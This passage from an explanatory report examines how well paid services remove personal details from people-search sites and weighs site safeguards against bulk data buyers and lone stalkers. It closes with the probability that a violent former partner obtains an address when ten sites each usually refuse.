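People can also try to remove their details from people-search sites before anyone searches. In 2024, Consumer Reports tested seven paid removal services with 32 volunteers and 13 sites. The services removed only 35 percent of listings within four months, while volunteers who sent the requests themselves got 70 percent removed within a week. The better services came close to that rate, and one that cost about $20 a year did nearly as well as one that cost $249.

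*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) examined four services with a different method and found them only somewhat better. The services removed 48 percent of the records they found, and participants said only 41 percent of the records found were about them. A service that sends requests about strangers with similar names can report many removals without protecting its customer much.

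These tests measured listings, but someone hiding from a violent former partner needs to know whether any copy of the address is left. If a service removes nine of a person's ten listings, a customer can still buy the tenth. An agent may also find the address in a property record that no removal service covers. California's DROP, which brokers must obey, should do better with the brokers' own copies, but it doesn't cover those property records either.

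### Ten thousand searches or one

The table shows how each measure would affect a client who wants files on 10,000 people and a customer who wants to find one.

| Measure | Client with 10,000 targets | Customer with one target |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Small extra cost per dossier, much larger for copying a whole site | No effect |
| Login walls and lawsuits | Legal risk, and a supply of fake accounts to maintain | Needs an account, but faces little risk |
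| Selfie check for face search | Blocks searches for other people | Blocks them on that site |
| Credentialing | Stops firms that cannot pass as legitimate | Stops most amateurs, unless they hire or know someone with access |
| Required reason | Little effect | Little effect |
| Automatic review of searches | Likely to notice the volume | Notices repeated tracking, misses one address search |
| Removal services | Leaves gaps in some files | Works only if no copy remains |

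The measures that could stop one determined customer limit what a search reveals, rather than how many searches the customer can run. They include refusing to search for another person's face, keeping home addresses out of search results, and releasing an address only after someone has confirmed the customer's reason for wanting it. These measures also block more honest users than search limits do, which is why companies that sell access have been slow to adopt them.

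Company safeguards work only if nearly every company that holds the data adopts them. If ten sites have a woman's address and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing to sell it to her former husband, independently of the others, he still has about a 65 percent chance of getting it from at least one. An AI agent can try all ten in a few minutes.
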